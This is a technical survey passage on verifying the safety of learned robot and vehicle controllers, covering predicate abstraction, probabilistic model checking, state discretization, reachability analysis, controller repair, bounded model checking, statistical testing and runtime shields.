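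They also compared PPA with nuXmv, a general model checker, by writing the controllers in its input language. For tree ensembles, PPA did better on the blocks problems and, for the most part, on the truck problem. Results were roughly even on the Beluga problems and on a version of the truck problem with an extra input. When the controller had to choose the best action among those possible in the current state, instead of the best action overall, some versions of nuXmv beat PPA on the problems where the two had been about even. For neural networks, nuXmv succeeded only in finding violations in the truck problem.

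### Controllers made of logical formulas

Another option is a formula neural network, which keeps the layers of a neural network but makes its neurons logical. Each hidden neuron computes either the AND or the OR of inputs selected during training. A final layer adds up weighted scores for the actions.

*Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Scherer Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) trained such networks to imitate ordinary ones on 26 problems. Most of the problems have over 100 million states, and the largest have at least 10⁴⁵. The training methods taught the networks either to pick the same action as the ordinary network or to reproduce its score for every action. Each PPA check was limited to 24 hours and 16 GB.

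The results below are for formula networks whose inputs are conditions from the problem description, such as "x = y + 1". The rates are averages over simulated runs.

| Controller | Reaches the goal | Fails | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Formula network, copies actions | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Formula network, copies scores | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

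PPA gave a verdict for many more of the formula networks than of the ordinary ones, but most of the additional verdicts were "unsafe", and the formula networks did not yield more safe controllers overall. Those that copied scores had as many proofs of safety as the ordinary networks but reached the goal much less often. Those that copied actions performed about as well as their teachers, but only one was proved safe.

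Many of the teachers had faults too. In 18 of the 21 problems where PPA gave no verdict on the ordinary network, Scherer Putrich and colleagues found unsafe runs by simulation alone. The advantage of formula networks is clearest for proofs of safety, which simulation can't provide. The two largest improvements cut verification time from 1,523 to 35 seconds and from 22,528 to 43 seconds, and both formula networks were safe.

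The networks that copied actions learned formulas with an average of 47 conditions when they had one input for every possible value of every variable, and six when their inputs were conditions from the problem description. Short formulas with yes-or-no inputs seem well suited to decision diagrams, but the study used Z3 for PPA's queries and did not try BDDs.

### How probable is a violation?

The studies so far check only whether a violation is possible. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends policy predicate abstraction (PPA) to calculate bounds on the probability of a violation. The bounds cover an unlimited horizon and assume the worst start state and the worst choices by the environment.

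Probabilities make false alarms harder to recognize, because a single bad run is no longer enough to show a violation. Suppose the limit on the violation probability is 0.3, and the program finds two unsafe paths through the groups, each with probability 0.2. Their sum, 0.4, exceeds the limit, but if one path is possible only from cell 4 and the other only from cell 5, no start state has that violation probability. The program must then add a predicate that separates the two start cells.

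Vinzent and colleagues tested 32 cases, using networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. They changed the benchmarks so that random events threatened safety. Blocks could fall onto the table, for example, and too many blocks on the table counted as a violation. The program had 12 hours and 4 GB to bring its upper and lower bounds within 0.05 of each other, and it did so in 16 cases. Here are some of the results for controllers that can't see action costs and may pick impossible actions:

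| Problem | Neurons per hidden layer | Violation probability | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 31,376 |

In ten of the 16 completed cases, the lower bound on the risk was at least 0.95. The smallest upper bound was 0.19. So the method can measure a high risk with useful precision, but it did not prove a low risk for any controller in the experiments. In all four truck cases, the program ran out of time or memory when the bounds were still 0.1 and 1.

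The same study tested five existing probabilistic model checkers, including Storm and PRISM. For these two, it also tested the versions that store states and probabilities in decision diagrams. All five tools ran out of time or memory on every case, except that the version of Storm that lists states individually solved one six-block case in 180 seconds. The new method solved that case in less than 80 seconds.

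This result is stronger evidence against giving a neural network to a standard model checker than against using decision diagrams. Vinzent and colleagues describe their encodings as straightforward. They added the network to the model as another component, with a variable for each neuron's value, so every intermediate result of the network's calculation became part of the state. Policy regions avoid this because they record only which action the controller picks.

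A model checker can also work with the controller's decisions instead of its neurons. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) combines a model of the environment, a trained controller and a formula about probabilities into one model that Storm can check. The controller may choose its actions at random. The method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm if the controller and the environment depend only on the current state.

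Run diagrams might help with one of the bottlenecks in probabilistic PPA. In eight of the 32 cases, the program had to collect more than 10,000 unsafe paths to check a single suspected violation. Vinzent and colleagues suggest investigating compact ways to store such sets of paths, and a run diagram is one. However, the paths in probabilistic PPA go through groups of states and can have any length, so the program would have to set a horizon.

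Schubert and Höller's policy regions could also supply the controller for a run diagram. Each action bit is true in the regions of the actions whose code has a 1 in that position, so the "or" of those regions is the function to substitute for that bit. The incremental regions would be enough, because the copy of the controller for a given step only has to be correct in the states the robot can reach by then. The size of the resulting diagram is unknown. Some searches on the four-block problems took 166 steps, and a run diagram over that horizon would need coin bits for every random event in those steps.

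## What if the state is continuous or the dynamics are unknown?

The calculations so far need a finite list of states and a known probability for every transition. Real robots rarely meet either requirement, because their positions and speeds are continuous and engineers usually have to estimate the wind from measurements.

### Cutting the state into cells

A decision diagram tests bits, so an engineer must first divide a continuous state space into finitely many numbered cells. The transitions between cells must cover everything the real system could do, so if the system can get from some point in one cell to some point in another, the model needs a transition from the first cell to the second.

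Every real run then has a matching run through the cells. If no run through the cells enters the hazard, no real run does either, so a "safe" verdict also holds for the real robot. An "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm, as in predicate abstraction, because a run through the cells can enter a cell at one point and leave it from another.

For example, suppose the hazard is everything to the left of the 1-meter mark in a corridor. The robot starts somewhere between 1.5 and 2 meters and stays put, and each gust pushes it 0.2 meters to the left. Two gusts can take it no farther than 1.1 meters, so it always satisfies a two-step rule. Whether the cells show this depends on their width:

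| Cell width | Possible positions after one step | After two steps | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0 to 2 m | 0 to 2 m | unsafe (false alarm) |
| 0.5 m | 1 to 2 m | 0.5 to 2 m | unsafe (false alarm) |
| 0.25 m | 1.25 to 2 m | 1 to 2 m | safe |

With half-meter cells, the first gust takes the robot to 1.3 meters at worst, but the cell that contains this point starts at 1 meter. From 1 meter, a second gust would push the robot into the hazard. Each step adds an error like this, so longer horizons tend to need finer cells.

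Fine cells become very numerous when the state has many variables. Ten variables with 8 bits each give 80 state bits, enough to number about 1.2 × 10²⁴ cells. Halving the cell width in every direction adds only ten bits but multiplies the number of cells by 1,024. A run diagram may stay small if most of the bits make no difference, but the upper limit on its size grows with the number of cells.

A "safe" verdict can still be wrong if the engineer overlooks either of two further details. A neural network may choose different actions at different points in a cell, so the transitions must cover all of those actions. The robot may also enter and leave the hazard between two decisions, so the check must cover the whole movement, not just the positions at each step.

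Probabilities are harder to carry over than yes-or-no verdicts. For example, if a gust comes with probability 1/2 and pushes the robot into the hazard only when the robot is to the left of 1.2 meters, then within the cell from 1 to 1.25 meters, the probability of a violation at the next step is 1/2 at some points and 0 at others. The average over the cell is 0.4, but using it assumes that the robot is equally likely to be anywhere in the cell. Without that assumption, the engineer can only say that the probability is between 0 and 1/2.

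A program can represent uncertainty about the robot's position within a cell as an extra bit in the diagram. Taking the minimum and maximum at that bit gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of satisfying the rule. If the bounds are too far apart to be useful, the engineer needs finer cells.

### Dynamics estimated from data

If an engineer estimates the probability of gusts at 0.10 but the true probability is 0.11, the diagram gives an exact answer for a corridor that differs from the real one.

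The usual measure of such an error is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real system assign to any set of next states. Here it is 0.01. If the total variation is at most η at every step, the model and the real system differ by at most τη in their probability of satisfying the rule over τ steps, whatever the controller. As with a copied controller, this is because their runs separate with probability at most η at each step if the two share as much randomness as possible. The rounding error of coin bits has the same kind of bound, but an engineer can reduce that error by adding coins, while reducing the estimation error takes more data.

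For the lazy robot in the original corridor, the model gives a probability of 0.349 of surviving ten steps. The true probability is 0.312, so the difference is 0.037, which is within the limit of 0.1.

Small values of η require a lot of data. According to Hoeffding's inequality, about 1.8 million observed steps are enough to be 95 percent sure that the estimated gust probability is within 0.001 of the true one. Over ten steps, that still leaves an error of up to one percentage point. If the wind differs from place to place, the engineer needs a separate estimate for each place. The model may also omit outcomes that never occurred in the data, so a verdict of "no run breaks the rule" could be false.

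Without a fixed horizon, even a tiny model error can reverse which controller looks safer. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, 2023) gives an example with two actions. In the real system, action A keeps the robot safe forever and action B leads to a violation. In the model, A fails with a small probability δ each time, and B takes the robot somewhere permanently safe with probability δ. A robot that keeps choosing A in the model will almost surely fail eventually, so the best controller for the model chooses B. In the real system, that controller always fails, while one that always chooses A never does.

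Over ten steps with δ = 0.001, the same model would still favor A, which succeeds with a probability of about 0.99.

More data doesn't fully solve the problem either. Jothimurugan proves that for safety rules without a time limit, no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal controller after a number of samples that doesn't depend on the unknown probabilities. However many samples the algorithm takes, δ could be so small that the rare outcomes probably never appear among them, so the algorithm can't tell apart two systems that need opposite actions. Yang and colleagues show that such a guarantee is possible exactly when a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies the rule. All rules that a run diagram can store meet this condition.

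### Enclosing every trajectory

Reachability tools for neural controllers work with continuous states directly. They begin with a shape, such as a box, that contains all the start states. They then compute a shape that contains every action the network could choose from those states, and another that contains every state the system could reach before the next decision. They repeat both steps until the end of the horizon. If none of the shapes touches the hazard, the controller is safe.

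This doesn't require a finite list of states, but it also doesn't give probabilities, because the shapes contain both likely and unlikely states. The tools also need equations for the dynamics. As with cells, a shape that touches the hazard may be a false alarm.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, present the results of a yearly "friendly competition" for such tools. In 2026, four tools tried 12 benchmarks. One of them, CORA, reached a verdict on 21 of its 23 test cases. It proved 14 safe or successful and found violations in the other seven. Here are some of its results:

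| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Result | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | proved | 3 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | proved | 33 |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | violation found | 7 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | no verdict | 95 |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | proved | 412 |
| Robot navigation, training on sets of states | 4 | 6 s | proved | 2 |
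| Cart and pole | 4 | 10 s | proved for fewer start states | 227 |

At 8 bits per variable, the quadrotor's 12 variables would take 96 bits, yet CORA needed only half a minute. The docking problem has four variables, but the computed shape grew out of control even though the simulated runs looked stable. The difficulty therefore depends on how fast errors accumulate as well as on the number of variables. The two navigation controllers suggest that training can greatly affect how fast errors accumulate.

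The proofs cover only the benchmark's start states, which can be a small set. For the cart and pole, CORA required shrinking the range of each of the four variables to 40 percent of its original size, leaving less than 3 percent of the original volume.

The verdict can also depend on how the benchmark models people. In an aircraft benchmark, neural networks tell a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can respond with any of several accelerations. CORA checked four initial climb rates and proved two safe for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration, but only one for a pilot who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together. The benchmark's full specification requires safety for every sequence of choices, which neither check covers. A decision diagram could model the pilot as an opponent and take the minimum over the choices, but we would first have to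 divide the altitudes and climb rates into cells.

Wang and Zhu, in *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks*, explain that reachability analysis becomes intractable over long horizons because it needs ever more precise shapes to keep the errors under control. They therefore split the task into short ones. If a car has to shuttle between two places forever, they train one controller for each direction and verify each trip separately. They also check that every round trip ends in a state from which the next trip is known to succeed, so the car can repeat the trips indefinitely. The method still assumes that the engineer knows the dynamics and a limit on the size of random disturbances.

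### Repairing a controller that fails the check

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) applies reachability analysis to the lookup-table circuits that Kresse and Lampert had trained but not verified. The circuits' sensor thresholds already divide the state space into cells, and the controller outputs a single action in each cell. The analysis splits its boxes of possible states at the cell boundaries, so it can use the exact action for each box instead of approximating a network's output. Within a cell, it still tracks a continuous box, which makes it more precise than a model that records only which cell the robot is in.

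If a box can reach the hazard, a program called ReachECO tries to repair the controller. It looks for a different action in the cell where the check failed. If no action is safe there, for example because a car is already going too fast to stop, the program goes back one step and searches for an action that allows two safe steps, and so on. A solver then chooses one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original controller. Finally, the program repeats the reachability analysis on the repaired controller.

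ReachECO certified all three docking controllers in the experiments, in 15 to 65 minutes each, even though the analysis required more than 850 steps. One controller needed no changes, and another needed changes in five cells. The third broke the safety rule in about 24 percent of simulated runs before repair, which changed 3,309 of more than 330 million cells. The start region was larger than the competition's, and no 2025 competition entry had fully certified even that smaller region. However, the competition uses a different controller, so the comparison is stronger evidence for choosing controllers that are easy to verify than for any one tool.

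On a cruise control task, ReachECO repaired five controllers so that they never hit the car in front, however long they ran. The start states covered about 96 percent of those from which braking can still prevent a collision. On a smaller version of the problem, verification and repair took 163 seconds on average when the program didn't record the states where a collision was unavoidable, and 3 seconds when it was given all of them in advance.

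These systems have few state variables and no random events. Kresse and colleagues consider scaling to more variables the most important challenge ahead.

### Bounded model checking of neural agents

Bounded model checking, which copies the system once per step, also works with real numbers. It produces a list of constraints for a solver instead of a decision diagram. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) applies this approach to several agents in an uncertain environment. The agents can be recurrent networks, whose memory has far too many possible values to list. The method doesn't require the states or the controller's memory to be finite, but it doesn't handle probabilities, and the whole system must be piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of finitely many linear parts. Networks with the common ReLU function, which replaces negative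 numbers with zero, meet this condition, but physical dynamics often don't.

The program first tries a fast method that computes a range for each quantity. Hosseini and colleagues show its weakness with a small recurrent network that has two inputs between 0 and 1. At each step, it computes

z′ = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z),

where z is its memory, which starts at 0. The first inner term is between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2, so their difference seems to be at most 1. The upper limit for z therefore rises by 1 at each step and reaches 3 after three steps. In fact, z always stays at 0, because the second term is never smaller than the first. The fast method misses this because it forgets that both terms depend on the same inputs.

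If the ranges don't settle the question, the program gives the exact constraints to a solver for mixed-integer linear programming, which handles linear constraints over real numbers and whole numbers. For rules with a fixed horizon, this always gives the right answer eventually. For rules without one, Hosseini and colleagues prove that the problem is undecidable, so no procedure can be both sound and complete, meaning always right and always able to reach a verdict. Their program combines several partial methods:

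- Unrolling can show that "always p" is false by finding a violation, but it can't show that it is true.
- A search for loops can show that "eventually p" is false, by finding a run that returns to an earlier state without ever satisfying p.
- An inductive invariant can show that "always p" is true. This is a set of states that contains all the start states, that no transition leaves, and in which p always holds.

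If none of these methods succeeds within the search limit, the answer is "unknown".

The researchers trained three recurrent networks to balance a pole on a cart and tested each with four limits on the pole's angle. The program proved in 5 to 12 seconds that the network with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons keeps the pole within each limit forever. It found violations of all four limits in under three seconds for the network with a single layer of 16 neurons. The network with a single layer of 32 neurons was much harder to check, and some of the searches ran out of time.

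Checking can be slow even over a fixed number of steps. In a simulated moon landing with wind, the program checked whether the lander's angle was within a limit after a given number of steps. Checking one step took at most a tenth of a second, while checking ten took between 396 and 553 seconds. This was about four times as fast as the best earlier method. In an environment with several agents, the time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

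The dynamics in these experiments contain sines and cosines, which the researchers replaced with piecewise-linear approximations. A proof about such an approximation applies to the original dynamics only if the approximation covers everything the original can do.

### Testing without a model

Random testing needs no equations, cells or access to the controller's inner workings. We run the robot N times and count the violations. If the probability of a violation in each run is p, the probability of seeing none in N independent runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls below 5 percent when p is greater than about 3/N, because ln 20 is about 3. After N runs without a violation, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the violation probability is below about 3/N.

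A thousand runs without a failure put an upper limit of 0.3 percent on the failure probability. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million such runs. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of state variables or the size of the network. But testing can't show that the failure probability is zero, or whether another controller would have done better.

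In the ReachECO experiments, a car controller reached its goal and avoided two obstacles in all 1,000 simulated runs, but the reachability analysis found a possible collision at the third step. The analysis succeeded after ReachECO changed the controller's action in 39 cells, some of which the simulated runs had almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the original controller had a rare fault or the analysis raised a false alarm. Both are consistent with the simulated runs, which, unlike a proof, do not rule out a violation probability of up to 0.3 percent.

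The limit of 3/N applies only to start states and conditions like those in the test. One of the docking controllers had no failures in simulated runs from the region the proof covers, but it failed in 4.4 percent of runs that started on a circle 130 meters from the target. If the tests take place in a simulator, a bound for the real robot must also allow for the model error, which adds at most τη.

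The confidence level also assumes a single test of a finished controller. A controller that fails in 0.3 percent of runs has about a 5 percent chance of passing 1,000 runs without a violation. If engineers test 20 versions with this failure rate, the probability that at least one passes is about 64 percent. They should therefore retest the version they select on new runs.

### Blocking unsafe actions at run time

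A shield is a filter between the controller and the robot. It tracks the run with a monitor and replaces any action that could lead to a violation. The controller can be any program, because the shield doesn't depend on how it works. This avoids encoding the network, which is the hardest part of the diagram method.

The run diagram for the rule already contains a shield. In the pass that treats the wind as an opponent, an action has value 1 if the robot can still satisfy the rule after taking it, and 0 otherwise. In the two-step corridor, the shield would block "stay" in cell 1 and allow both actions in cell 2. The controller that follows the lamp would then satisfy the rule with probability 1 instead of 0.75, and the shield would override it in half of its runs. The shield would override the lazy robot whenever it was in cell 1.

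With a shield, the engineer doesn't learn whether the controller itself is safe, because the shielded robot may be safe even if its controller is terrible. Frequent overrides may also keep the robot from doing its job. The shield also needs a model that covers everything the environment can do, sensors that correctly identify the state, and a start state from which a safe action exists. If the real wind can push the robot two cells but the model only includes pushes of one cell, the shield may allow an action that leads to the hazard.

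A shield also has to check far enough ahead. One that checks only the next step would let a car accelerate toward a wall until it was too late to brake. A run diagram has a similar problem because it doesn't cover a collision one step past its horizon. ReachECO ran 1,453 searches for safe actions while repairing the car controller. One safe step was enough in 1,358 of them, but the other 95 had to look two or three steps ahead. The larger cruise control problem required searches of at least 11 steps unless the hopeless states had already been identified.

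Kresse and colleagues describe their repaired controllers as closely related to shields, since each repair overrides the original controller in certain cells. But ReachECO works out the overrides in advance, so the robot needs no safety calculations while it runs. In their tests, average reward did not fall after repair for any of the three docking controllers, and it rose from 2,434 to 3,861 across the five cruise controllers, which had performed poorly before repair.

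Knowing which states the robot can reach also reduces the number of overrides needed. For the docking controllers, the repairs added between 0 and about 6,400 lookup tables to the circuit. A simpler patch covering every safe cell from which the controller could break the rule, including cells the robot never reaches, would have added at least 87,000.
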